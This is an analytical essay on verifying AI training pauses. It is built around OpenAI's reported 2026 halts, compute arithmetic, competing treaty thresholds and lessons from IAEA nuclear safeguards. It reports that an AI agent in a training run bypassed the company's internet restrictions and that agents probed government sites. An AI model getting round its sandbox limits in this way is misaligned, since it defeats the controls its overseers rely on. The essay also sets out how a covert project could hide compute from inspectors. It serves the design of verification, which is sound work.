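# Undeclared compute and the verification of AI restraint

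## What inspecting declared clusters leaves unproved

Verifying AI restraint means checking a company's or state's claim that it has stopped, slowed or limited the training of its most capable AI systems. Such training needs a great deal of compute, the computing power that specialised AI chips supply. Because the chips are physical objects, many proposals for checking a pause start with the hardware. The restrained party declares where its large groups of chips are, and inspectors look at what those chips are doing. But the declaration comes from the party whose restraint is in doubt. Any capacity it could train on but has not declared is undeclared compute, and inspectors can check every declared chip without learning whether such capacity exists.

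### OpenAI's pause of September 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped training its most capable models. An AI agent in one of its training runs had bypassed the company's internet restrictions on 20 September. OpenAI stopped that run and then decided to pause "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). (Inference means running a model rather than training it.) The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reported that this was the company's second halt in three months and that OpenAI promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards".

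OpenAI's pause was a voluntary safety measure, and the company had not promised anyone proof. It is still a useful test case because a rival company or government would want to rely on this kind of statement if they ever negotiated over pauses. Such a rival would have learned almost nothing by querying ChatGPT, since a model still in training is not yet a product. Neither newspaper's account names the machines that OpenAI halted or any outside body that confirmed the halt.

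Even the scope of the pause is unclear. If "with tool-use" qualifies only "inference", OpenAI stopped all training of these models. If it qualifies the whole phrase, training without tools could have continued. OpenAI's later wording fits this second, narrower reading a little better. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes the company as writing, when work restarted, that it had resumed "reinforcement learning (RL) training and internal inference of our frontier models". Reinforcement learning is a later stage of training, in which a model attempts tasks and receives a reward for success. The quoted statement does not mention the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text and other data.

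An earlier pause, in August, was openly partial. For two weeks, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to deploy. It also held back its largest planned run, but smaller-scale training and evaluations continued, as Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). There is nothing improper about a partial pause, but it means that "we have paused training" can describe very different amounts of running hardware.

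On 23 October OpenAI said that it had resumed training on 1 October after its September pause, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anyone relying on that announcement would have believed the pause was still in effect for 22 days after it ended. Outsiders also have no way to settle when the pause began. OpenAI said it lasted 11 days, which would date its start to 20 September, the day of the incident, when the company had stopped one run. The Los Angeles Times dates the wider halt to hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September, which would make the general pause nearer six days long.

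OpenAI has let outsiders in for other purposes. METR and Redwood Research, two nonprofits that study AI safety, each sent a researcher into the company for a pilot review from 21 July to 11 August, before the September pause. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. They had an escort on site, and OpenAI kept the right to redact sensitive information from their published summary.

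On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements for a further round of work with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's list of what they may see, which includes model checkpoints (saved copies of a model partway through training), source code, monitoring systems and discussions with researchers. The list does not include an inventory of chips or contracts for rented computing capacity. OpenAI describes the work as a study of alignment and safeguards, so it concerns how the models behave and whether the company would notice if they misbehaved.

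Critics have objected that Apollo's access is too limited even for studying model behaviour. *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (Mother Jones, 2026) reports that OpenAI will select the staff whom Apollo may speak to and may withhold information on grounds of security or intellectual property. In *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says that no assessor can read employees' internal Slack messages. These limits matter for undeclared compute too, because an assessor might learn of undeclared machines from a stray message or an unscripted conversation. But even with full access, a team studying model behaviour would not be counting OpenAI's hardware.

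This gap in verification would be easier to accept if people trusted what the companies say. Olson (2026), in *Why a swift AI pause is unlikely*, calls distrust of the industry the critical barrier to overseeing it, and extends that distrust to safety advocates from within the industry.

### Compute, chips and clusters

The basic unit of compute is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A training run produces a model. For weeks or months, chips work through batches of data or practice tasks and adjust the model's internal numbers after each batch. Researchers measure the size of a run by its total FLOP and the speed of a chip by how many FLOP it can perform per second.

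AI chips differ in speed, so adding up a mixed stock requires a common unit. The usual one is the H100-equivalent, named after a data-centre chip that Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 can perform roughly 10^15 FLOP per second (a million billion) at the numerical precision common in training. A chip that is two and a half times as fast counts as 2.5 H100-equivalents, so 4,000 such chips count as 10,000.

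No single chip could train a leading model in a useful time, so developers join thousands of them with fast networking to share one training run. A set of chips joined in this way is a cluster. A data centre is the building around the equipment, and one building may house several clusters, so an inspector who knows about a building doesn't necessarily know about every cluster in it.

Frontier training aims to match or exceed the most capable existing models, and it includes reinforcement learning after the first stage. A pledge or agreement to restrain it would normally set a compute threshold, an amount of FLOP above which training is prohibited or needs oversight.

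### Correct and complete

A declaration can be incorrect or incomplete. It is correct if the clusters it lists have the locations, sizes and uses that the party claims, and complete if it leaves nothing out. An inspector can test correctness by checking each item on the list, but has no equivalent procedure for completeness, because omissions are not on the list.

A tax inspector faces the same difficulty when a taxpayer hands over statements for three bank accounts. Even if the inspector reconciles every entry and finds no errors, the taxpayer may have a fourth account, and spending more time checking the first three would not reveal it.

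Suppose a verifier initially sees a 20% chance that a party has a hidden cluster. Inspectors then visit every declared cluster and find nothing wrong. An honest party would pass such an inspection nearly always, say 99 times in 100. A party with a hidden cluster would pass nearly as often, say 97 times in 100, because it would keep the forbidden work away from its declared clusters. By Bayes' rule, the chance of a hidden cluster falls from 20% to 0.2 × 0.97 / (0.2 × 0.97 + 0.8 × 0.99), or about 19.7%. These inputs are invented, but the estimate would barely change with any others, however thoroughly the declared clusters were inspected, so long as honest and dishonest parties passed at nearly the same rate.

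Inspecting declared clusters can still provide some evidence, because a dishonest party may pass less often than an honest one. A party that trains a model in secret may want to use it, and a large declared cluster is the convenient place to run a model for many users. Inspectors who demand a training history for every model there would find one with no history or an inconsistent one. If that risk cut the dishonest party's pass rate from 97% to 70%, the same clean inspection would lower the verifier's estimate of the probability of cheating to about 15%. This check works only if the party runs the model on a declared cluster, so a covert project that used its own undeclared machines would avoid it.

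Evidence about whether a declaration is complete has to come from outside the declaration, such as a count of the chips that factories have made, power use that a building's stated purpose doesn't explain, or testimony from someone who worked there. Nuclear inspectors had to learn this about undeclared facilities.

### Where the search for hidden clusters fits

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the research organisation RAND that had not yet been formally peer reviewed, turns the distinction into a framework for checking rules on AI. It calls the restrained party the Prover and the checking party the Verifier. It focuses on "large-scale" compute, meaning thousands of high-end chips working for several months. One rule it aims to make checkable is a halt, under which a developer refrains from further work on a model while it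 would pose unmanageable security risks.

They choose to account for compute rather than for some other ingredient of AI. Electricity has too many other uses, so accounting for it would mean prying into much more of the economy. Algorithms and data fit on storage devices that take up very little room. Under their scheme organisations would declare, confidentially, both the large clusters they own and the uses they make of large clusters, and the Verifier would then have four things to establish:

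- 1A: the Prover actually did what it declared, so that each declared model and output came about in the way it claims.
- 1B: the declared activity, taken as accurate, obeys the rules.
- 2A: the Prover has made no undeclared large-scale use of its declared clusters.
- 2B: the Prover has no undeclared large-scale clusters that it could use for violations.

If all four hold, it follows logically that no large-scale violation has occurred, with one exception that Baker and colleagues point out. A Prover could commit violations in two places at once, each just under the size limit but together over it. They address this with a safety margin, for instance setting the limit for each part at half the limit for the whole.

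Inspecting declared clusters can, in principle, settle 1A, 1B and 2A. For 2A, a Verifier who suspects that a declared cluster is doing extra work knows where it is and could fit power meters or tap the network between the chips, though the RAND paper stresses that much of this equipment still needs development. For 2B, the Verifier doesn't know where to send the equipment. A successful inspection therefore leaves 2B open, and 2B is the problem of undeclared compute proper.

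Excellent work on three parts doesn't make up for weak work on the fourth, because the Prover chooses where to cheat. Baker and colleagues reason that a Prover who wants to avoid getting caught will pick the part with the lowest chance of detection, so the chance for the whole regime is roughly the lowest of the four. If a regime would catch 95% of violations under 1A, 1B and 2A but 20% under 2B, its overall detection probability is about 20%, and raising the 95% to 99% wouldn't change that.

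The rule is approximate, and of its listed exceptions, cost matters most here. Secretly misusing a declared cluster takes no new hardware, while a large undeclared cluster may cost billions of dollars, so some Provers would accept a greater risk of detection to save the money. A company short of cash might do that, but a state that believed its security was at stake probably would not.

### Four kinds of undeclared compute

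Within 2B, Baker and colleagues separate undeclared clusters inside known AI data centres from those that stand alone. This division suits inspectors, who can at least walk through the whole of a building they already know about. For working out which records would reveal a cluster, it is more useful to sort undeclared compute by who owns the chips, where they are and how widely the party has spread them. This gives four kinds.

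A state is much more likely than a company to hide a data centre that it owns, because it can put the site on a military base, pay for it from a secret budget and punish staff who talk. A company would need a power supply, building permits, lenders and a workforce, which would be hard to hide from the government of the country where it builds. A hidden corporate site of any significant size is therefore most plausible with that government's help. Company accounts would not expose such a site, because they usually don't break down spending on buildings and equipment by site. A state would leave its hidden sites off any list of data centres it published.

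Renting is the easier way for a company to keep compute undeclared. A developer that leases most of its machines from cloud providers could publish a full and honest list of the data centres it owns while leaving out nearly everything it trains on. A register of chip owners would miss this too, because it would list the cluster under the provider's name. This is one reason to make organisations declare the compute they use as well as the compute they own, as the RAND scheme does. The provider might still not know, or might not report, what its customer is running, and Baker and colleagues list whether to blame the provider or the user as a separate problem. A state could also rent compute through a company that hides its connection to the government.

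A company or state can own or rent computing capacity abroad. A company might hold it through a foreign subsidiary, and a state might use machines in a friendly country or one outside the agreement. A domestic chip register, a domestic licensing scheme, and inspections that stop at the border all miss this capacity. Baker and colleagues therefore want commitments from every state that hosts large-scale compute, since a host outside the agreement could train on its machines itself or rent them to a party inside it.

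An operator could avoid a reporting rule that applies site by site by using many small sites together. If only sites above 5,000 H100-equivalents must be reported, ten sites of 4,000 hold 40,000 in total and none has to be reported. A company with many modest server rooms could try this, and so could a state able to requisition machines from universities and firms. Baker and colleagues close this gap in the rule by counting all chips under one controller as a single cluster, even if they are in many places, but that definition does not help anyone find the sites. Training across distant sites also has technical drawbacks, which reduce the gain.

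The kinds of undeclared compute overlap, and a covert project could combine them, for example by renting a few thousand chips at a time in several countries. Each record would then miss the project for a different reason. If OpenAI had listed its own buildings and proved that every machine in them was idle, that would have covered only the domestic, company-owned part of the compute it might train on.

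### How long a hidden run would take

Whether any of this capacity is worth hiding depends on how quickly it could finish a run. The time is

T = C / (n × p × u)

where C is the total FLOP of the run, n is the number of chips, p is the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second, and u is the utilisation, the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. Utilisation falls well short of 1 because chips wait for data from memory and from each other, and because some of them break down.

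A very large training run might use about 10^26 FLOP. At a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and a utilisation of 0.4, 10,000 H100-equivalents perform 10^4 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that rate, the run takes 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days. With the same chips and utilisation, the time is inversely proportional to the number of chips.

| H100-equivalents | Time for 10^26 FLOP at a utilisation of 0.4 |
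|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 2,900 days (nearly 8 years) |
| 10,000 | about 289 days |
| 30,000 | about 96 days |
| 100,000 | about 29 days |

If utilisation drops to 0.2, as it might when the chips are far apart and spend more time waiting for one another, every figure in the right-hand column doubles.

The formula also gives a feel for the other numbers in this section. The RAND paper's "thousands of chips for several months" comes to about 1.6 × 10^25 FLOP if one reads it as 5,000 H100-equivalents for 90 days. The 22 days between the restart of OpenAI's training and the announcement of 23 October would be enough for 100,000 H100-equivalents to perform about 7.6 × 10^25 FLOP, three quarters of the run in the table. (That is an illustration of what three weeks can hold, and not an estimate of what OpenAI did.)

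The formula implies a trade-off between the size of a covert project and how long it must stay hidden. A project with 10,000 H100-equivalents has a smaller installation to hide but must hide it for most of a year. One with 100,000 could finish in a month, but would first have to acquire, house and power ten times as many chips.

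## How much hidden compute would matter

No verifier could find every undeclared AI chip, and most of them would be harmless. A search therefore needs a threshold, the smallest hidden capacity that would defeat the purpose of the restraint. Nuclear inspectors use such a threshold, called the significant quantity, which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which a state might be able to make one bomb. The equivalent for AI is a significant amount of compute, the smallest undeclared capacity that could produce a dangerous forbidden system before the verifier would probably find it.

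Rearranging the training-time formula gives the number of hidden chips that would matter as n = C / (T × p × u), where T is how long the project can stay hidden. Most of the dispute is about C, the FLOP needed to train such a system. Published proposals for a halt set limits that differ by a factor of a thousand, and C falls as training methods improve.

### What each proposal would forbid

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes the strictest limit. Its draft treaty, led by the United States and China, would aim to delay superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at every cognitive task), possibly for decades. The parties would forbid training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP would need written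 approval from on-site American and Chinese inspectors, and any cluster above 16 H100-equivalents would have to be in a declared, monitored facility.

*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) would start the ban a thousand times higher, at 10^27 FLOP, and would also limit running an AI system to 10^20 FLOP per second. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and reports specific thresholds for four of them. It lists *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, as another ban at 10^27 FLOP, with licensing above 10^25 FLOP.

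Two of their entries look firmer than the originals. They list *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) as proposing a ban at 10^25 FLOP. Its passage on thresholds, however, gives that figure only as an example of the "initial ceiling" that regulatory proposals cite, and crossing it would bring closer scrutiny. Koopmanschap is an author of both papers, so the later entry may reflect what he and his colleagues intended, but 10^25 is best read as an illustration. They also class Aguirre's lower tier, at 10^25 FLOP, as licensing, but his worked example has companies register such runs in a government database, a lighter requirement.

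| Proposal | Ban on training | Lighter duty | Limit on hardware or speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP; 10^23 for further training of existing models | Approval and monitoring above 10^22 FLOP | Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No firm figure in the passage on thresholds | 10^25 FLOP, as an example | 10^20 FLOP per second, as an example |
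| Miotti and colleagues, as listed by Koopmanschap and Barten | 10^27 FLOP | Licence above 10^25 FLOP | Ban above 10^19 FLOP per second; licence above 10^17 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | Registration above 10^25 FLOP | Cap of 10^20 FLOP per second on running a system; regular remote permission for clusters above 10^18 |

Different purposes explain most of the thousandfold gap. Scher and colleagues want AI capabilities to stop roughly where they are. They argue that nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous and that too high a limit could be catastrophic, so they chose one slightly below the compute of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. They also want the limit to allow for better training methods, which will make a 10^24 FLOP model more capable. They cite the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which required the naval powers to scrap dozens of large warships,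 as a precedent for setting a limit below what already exists.

Aguirre wants to hold general AI at roughly human level while a large AI industry continues, so he has to set his ban's compute limit above the level of most existing models. He concedes that better algorithms may eventually require a lower limit, or make a compute limit useless.

They also count compute differently. Aguirre includes all the computation that fed into a model, so the total for a distilled model, which learns from the outputs of a larger one, includes the larger model's training. Scher and colleagues limit each training run separately. A small model distilled from a giant one could therefore count as 10^27 FLOP under Aguirre's rules and 10^24 under theirs.

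Regulations have used similar figures for a milder purpose. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two examples. The European Union's AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose systemic risk, and a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, required developers to notify the government about models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Because neither rule bans training above its threshold, they offer little guidance on how large a secret run would have to be to cause harm.

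### Chips, months and megawatts

The conversions below again assume 10^15 FLOP per second per chip and 40% utilisation. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a facility of 10,000 H100-equivalents needs about 10 megawatts of power, or one kilowatt per chip.

| Training compute | H100-equivalents to finish in 90 days | Power | Time on 10,000 H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 FLOP | 3 | 3 kW | 42 minutes |
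| 10^23 FLOP | 32 | 32 kW | 7 hours |
| 10^24 FLOP | 320 | 0.3 MW | 3 days |
| 10^25 FLOP | 3,200 | 3 MW | 29 days |
| 10^26 FLOP | 32,000 | 32 MW | 9.5 months |
| 10^27 FLOP | 320,000 | 320 MW | 8 years |

Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s would reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, compared with 18 days and five years under the table's assumptions. Their times are shorter because they assume 50% utilisation and 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles an H100's peak speed. A verifier relying on the table could therefore underestimate how fast a skilled project can compute by a factor of about 2.5.

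*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) estimates that renting the hardware for 10^25 FLOP would cost about $10 million, and for 10^26 about $104 million, including an extra 50% for bugs and failures. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s cost about $500,000 to buy, so 10,000 would cost a little over $300 million before the building and its power supply. Many governments and a good number of companies could afford that.

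Developers of the largest models rarely publish their training compute. Outside estimates for 2025 put the biggest runs at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which is 500 times the threshold for the ban that Scher and colleagues propose and half of Aguirre's limit. If the largest runs kept growing four- to fivefold a year, as they had until 2024, they would have passed 2 × 10^27 FLOP by late 2026 and exceeded Aguirre's limit too, but this is an extrapolation. Repeating a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days would take about 160,000 H100-equivalents and 160 megawatts, while 10,000 H100-equivalents would need about four years.

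These numbers are small compared with the world's stock of frontier AI chips, which Koopmanschap and Barten put at 20.2 million, citing the research organisation Epoch AI. Ten thousand chips are about 0.05% of that total, and the 320,000 needed to reach 10^27 FLOP in 90 days are 1.6%. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million chips remain unaccounted for. If those were all H100-equivalents in one cluster, they could perform about 3 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. Nobody suggests that such a cluster exists, but the chips missing from current ownership records could be enough to violate every ban in the table of proposals.

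### The target shrinks every year

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less compute. If the compute required falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C FLOP today will take C / g^t after t years, and the significant amount of compute shrinks at the same rate. Estimates of g vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

Scher and colleagues use a figure of about 3 a year, from a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues that judged a decade of language models by how accurately they predict text. Estimates of about 6 a year come from comparing newer models by their benchmark scores, which reflect skills such as coding and mathematics. The highest estimates, 16 to 60 a year, are for catch-up progress, meaning how much less compute a follower needs each year to match a level someone else has already reached. A follower can copy published methods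 and train on the leader's outputs, so the compute it needs falls faster than the leader's.

The next table applies each rate to a hidden cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents. It shows how long the cluster would need to match what 5 × 10^26 FLOP could achieve at the start, if the project waited one, three or five years and then used the best methods available.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | After 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
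|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 16 months | 54 days | 6 days |
| 6 times | 8 months | 7 days | 4.5 hours |
| 16 times (catch-up) | 90 days | 8.5 hours | 2 minutes |
| 60 times (catch-up) | 24 days | 10 minutes | under a second |

The figure in the bottom right-hand corner is not credible. A catch-up rate measured over a year or two can't compound for five, because a follower eventually runs out of things to copy. Such a rate also doesn't show whether the follower could pass the leader. The threefold and sixfold annual rates may continue past the old frontier if developers keep finding new ideas. After three years, a run of 10^26 FLOP would be equivalent to about five of the largest runs of 2025 at the threefold rate, or 43 at the sixfold rate.

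The one-year column is the most useful for a verifier because it requires the least extrapolation. Within a year of a halt, the wait with 10,000 chips falls from four years to between three and a half weeks and 16 months.

The same arithmetic shows how long a limit's safety margin lasts. The ban at 10^24 FLOP starts 500 times below the largest runs of 2025, while a ban at 10^27 FLOP has no such margin. If the compute needed to match those runs falls by a factor of 3 each year, a model at the 10^24 limit would match them after 5.7 years. The time drops to about 3.5 years at a factor of 6, and to about 2.2 and 1.5 years at the two catch-up rates.

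A steady yearly rate also hides jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that a single invention, the transformer (the design behind modern language models), cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of average progress. After another jump of that size, a verifier would have to look for clusters about a seventh as large, and might not know it.

Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using broad capability tests to keep a threshold up to date. When a model reaches a given score with less compute than earlier models needed, regulators would lower the threshold to match. Scher and colleagues would let the head of their treaty's technical body make immediate changes to the limits, lasting 30 days, when waiting would pose a security risk. They also permit monitored runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, partly so that the authority can see how efficient training has become.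 Both schemes depend on models that the authority can test. A covert project that found a better method would keep it secret, and the official threshold would then be too high for that project.

How fast the compute needed falls also depends on who is still doing research. If one company pauses, its rivals keep publishing, and a hidden project can use whatever they release. Scher and colleagues propose restricting frontier AI research for this reason. A later paper, *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), gives what it calls a speculative estimate that criminalising this research would cut the effort to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level. If progress slowed in proportion to effort, and effort fell to a tenth, the compute needed would fall by a factor of about 1.12 a year instead of 3, or 1.7 over five years instead of 243.

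### What a count of training FLOP misses

All of these conversions assume that a dangerous system is trained from scratch in one long run, but a covert project would have little reason to do that. Anyone with a copy of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, can continue training from there. As of mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP and had openly released the weights of many of them. A state might also steal the weights of a leading model, and a company that has paused already has its own.

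Scher and colleagues respond with a much lower limit, 10^23 FLOP, on further training of models that predate the agreement. Their own figures suggest that this limit would be hard to enforce. They chose 16 H100s as the largest unmonitored cluster partly because it would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, which they call "somewhat impractical", but the same cluster would reach 10^23 FLOP in 73 days. The 16-chip limit is if anything too loose for a project that starts from existing weights, even though on these assumptions the chips would need a thousand years to repeat the largest training runs of 2025.

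Reinforcement learning is the clearest example of what further training can achieve. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by adding reinforcement learning and other later training to the base version of V3. Scher and colleagues put V3 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP and R1 at about 4 × 10^24. The difference between two rounded estimates is unreliable, but it suggests that the added training took on the order of 10^24 FLOP or less. A cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents could do that much in three days, and nearly four times as much in the 11 days that OpenAI gave for its September pause.

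A hidden project could also save compute through distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one that someone else has already trained. Aguirre's accounting would make the smaller model illegal if the larger model's compute put it over the limit. This would help more with prosecuting a project than with finding it, since the hidden cluster still needs only enough chips to train the smaller model. If the larger model is a commercial service, the provider's logs may show an unusual volume of queries, but a project using openly released weights can generate the outputs itself.

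Citing work by Barnett, Scher reports that developers found about half of the algorithmic innovations in Llama 3 (a Meta model) and DeepSeek-V3 with fewer than 8 H100-equivalents, or around 10^21 FLOP. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and the benefits of some of the most important innovations vary with scale. A project trying to push past the frontier therefore has to test its ideas on many more chips, in addition to the hardware it needs for its final run. The public evidence does not settle the dispute over whether compute is the main constraint on frontier research.

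The most serious omission is running existing models, which involves no training. Generating one token (a word or part of one) takes roughly 2 FLOP for each parameter the model uses. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, 10,000 H100-equivalents at 10% of peak speed could produce about 5 million tokens a second, enough for 100,000 copies working at 50 tokens a second each. If the model is good at AI research, such a cluster is a large hidden laboratory that never breaks a training limit. Aguirre's cap on running speed would not restrict it, because the cluster's peak is a tenth of the 10^20 FLOP per second that he allows.

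Scher and colleagues thought that models as of August 2025 were not obviously able to advance superintelligence much in this way. But Scher, writing in 2026, expects AI systems to be doing a substantial share of AI research, perhaps all of it, by the time any agreement comes into force.

### When a small project falls behind

A good reply to much of this is that, while compute drives progress, a project with few chips falls behind one with many, because the larger project can take the same shortcuts. Suppose a legal, supervised programme has 300,000 H100-equivalents and a covert one has 10,000. If both use the same methods and those methods improve threefold each year, the covert project needs about three years to reach the legal programme's current level, and by then the legal programme will have advanced further. Its larger experiments should also show it sooner which ideas work at scale.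 On this view, a verifier can tolerate small hidden clusters as long as someone trustworthy stays ahead of them.

The reply assumes that legal projects stay ahead of covert ones. Under a complete halt, legal projects stop advancing and a covert project that continues can catch up. One that starts three years behind the old frontier still reaches it in three years. And if the danger lies in a system reaching some absolute level of capability, as Scher and colleagues believe, a covert project that reaches that level is dangerous even if another project got there first.

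Ideas that work at small scale would also weaken the reply, especially a new approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods. Automated research would weaken it too, if a few thousand chips running capable models could find better methods faster than the rest of the world shares them. That depends partly on whether compute is a bottleneck for research, which is still disputed. If large experiments are indispensable, 100,000 artificial researchers on a hidden cluster would spend most of their time waiting for chips. If they aren't, a verifier could learn rather little about how far the project could get from the number of hidden chips.

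The size of cluster a verifier needs to look for therefore depends on the kind of restraint. If the restraint is a short pause on training new frontier models from scratch, the verifier needs to look for clusters of hundreds of thousands of chips, since nothing smaller could finish a training run before the pause ends. If the pause also covers reinforcement learning on models the company already has, a few thousand chips would matter.

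For a long international halt, the search target can be higher than the legal limit. A secret run just above 10^24 FLOP would break the treaty that Scher and colleagues propose, and 320 chips could complete it in 90 days, but the resulting model might be no more capable than models whose weights anyone can download. The legal limit is low to leave a margin for error. A reasonable initial search target is 10,000 H100-equivalents, because a cluster of that size can perform 10^26 FLOP in under a year. If the compute needed for a given capability kept falling by a factor of 3 each year, the equivalent target after five years would be about 40 chips. If research restrictions slowed the fall to a factor of 1.12 each year, it would be about 5,800.

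## How nuclear inspectors search for undeclared facilities

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear inspectorate, has spent more than sixty years checking what states tell it about their nuclear material. For the first thirty, it mostly checked whether declarations were correct. It began to search seriously for omissions only after 1991, when Iraq turned out to have run a large secret weapons programme while passing its inspections. The agency's record since then is the best available evidence of how well an outside body can search for something a state wants to hide.

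### Counting declared material

The IAEA calls its checks safeguards. Countries that sold reactors or reactor fuel wanted assurance that buyers would not use them for weapons, so early safeguards covered the specific items sold. *The IAEA's Safeguards System as the Non-Proliferation Treaty's Verification Mechanism* (Carlson, Kuchinov and Shea, 2020) describes this first version as facility-oriented and item-specific.

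The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, widened the scope of safeguards. States without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to put all their nuclear material under safeguards. INFCIRC/153, the 1972 model text for these safeguards agreements, gives the IAEA the right and the duty to ensure that safeguards cover all the material in a state's peaceful nuclear activities. That already included anything the state had failed to declare, but in practice inspectors worked from the declaration.

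Most of this work is bookkeeping. For each area of a plant, inspectors calculate

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

where MUF stands for "material unaccounted for". The operator supplies the records and takes a physical inventory. Inspectors weigh and sample some of the material themselves, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) is almost never exactly zero, because nobody can measure powders, gases and solutions perfectly and some material sticks to the pipes. Suppose a plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%. The uncertainty is 80 kilograms, so inspectors could not detect a loss of 8 kilograms by checking the books alone.

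INFCIRC/153 sets the goal of detecting the diversion of a significant quantity of nuclear material in good time. One significant quantity is 8 kilograms of plutonium or, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The IAEA bases its detection deadlines on how long a state would need to turn the material into a weapon. Inspectors aim to detect a diversion within about a month for separated plutonium or highly enriched uranium, three months for plutonium in spent fuel, and a year for low-enriched uranium.

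### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had joined the NPT and declared the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad. Inspectors came about twice a year and found the fuel where it should have been. But from about 1982, Iraq was also building a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at Tuwaitha that inspectors had no routine right to enter. Its main method used huge magnets to separate uranium isotopes. The United States had abandoned this method after the 1940s as too inefficient, so few analysts were watching for it.

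The programme came to light because Iraq lost the Gulf War of 1991, after which the UN Security Council gave the IAEA the right to go almost anywhere in the country. In June, inspectors using American satellite images and a defector's account caught up with lorries carrying the magnet equipment, and in September another team seized documents on weapon design. By then the enrichment effort was about nine years old. The declared fuel was still there, so the bookkeeping had not failed, but Iraq had done its secret work with other material. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), an earlier study by the RAND framework's lead author, says that this near miss drove policymakers to strengthen the system greatly.

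A year later, inspectors showed that North Korea's declaration was incomplete without finding anything hidden. North Korea told the IAEA in 1992 that it had separated plutonium only once, about 90 grams in 1990, from damaged fuel rods. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon reprocessing plant, and laboratories worked out when the plutonium had been separated.

They could do this because plutonium contains a kind of clock. One of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14.3 years. Chemical separation removes the americium, which sets the clock back to zero. If R is the ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 in a sample, and one ignores the much slower decay of americium, the time since separation in years is

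t = (14.3 / ln 2) × ln(1 + R)

A ratio of americium-241 to plutonium-241 of 0.05 means the plutonium was separated about one year earlier, 0.10 about two years and 0.16 about three. The Yongbyon samples indicated separations in 1989, 1990 and 1991, and the plutonium did not match the waste that had supposedly come from the same fuel.

The IAEA could not tell from this whether North Korea had kept back grams or kilograms. American satellite images suggested that two undeclared sites held waste from the earlier work, which might have settled the question. In February 1993 the agency demanded a special inspection, which INFCIRC/153 allows at places inspectors do not routinely visit. North Korea refused, and the next month it announced that it would leave the NPT. The inspectors had caught the inconsistency within months of the first declaration, but North Korea continued its programme and tested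 a nuclear weapon in 2006.

### What the Additional Protocol added

The IAEA responded to Iraq with a reform effort called Programme 93+2. *IAEA Safeguards* (Rockwood, Mayhew and colleagues, 2019) recounts that the effort ended in May 1997, when the agency's board approved the Model Additional Protocol, INFCIRC/540. States can choose whether to accept the protocol, which adds to their existing agreement.

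Under the protocol, a state must declare much more than nuclear material. It must describe its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, even where no nuclear material is involved, and every building on a nuclear site. It must also report its uranium mines, its factories for sensitive parts such as centrifuge rotors, its trade in specialised equipment, and its nuclear plans for the next ten years. The first declaration is due 180 days after the protocol takes effect, with updates every year.

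Inspectors can check each extra item in the declaration against the others. If a factory makes more rotors than the declared centrifuges need, they can ask where the rest went. Preparing the declaration can also reveal past violations. In 2004, while compiling its first one, South Korea told the IAEA that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier.

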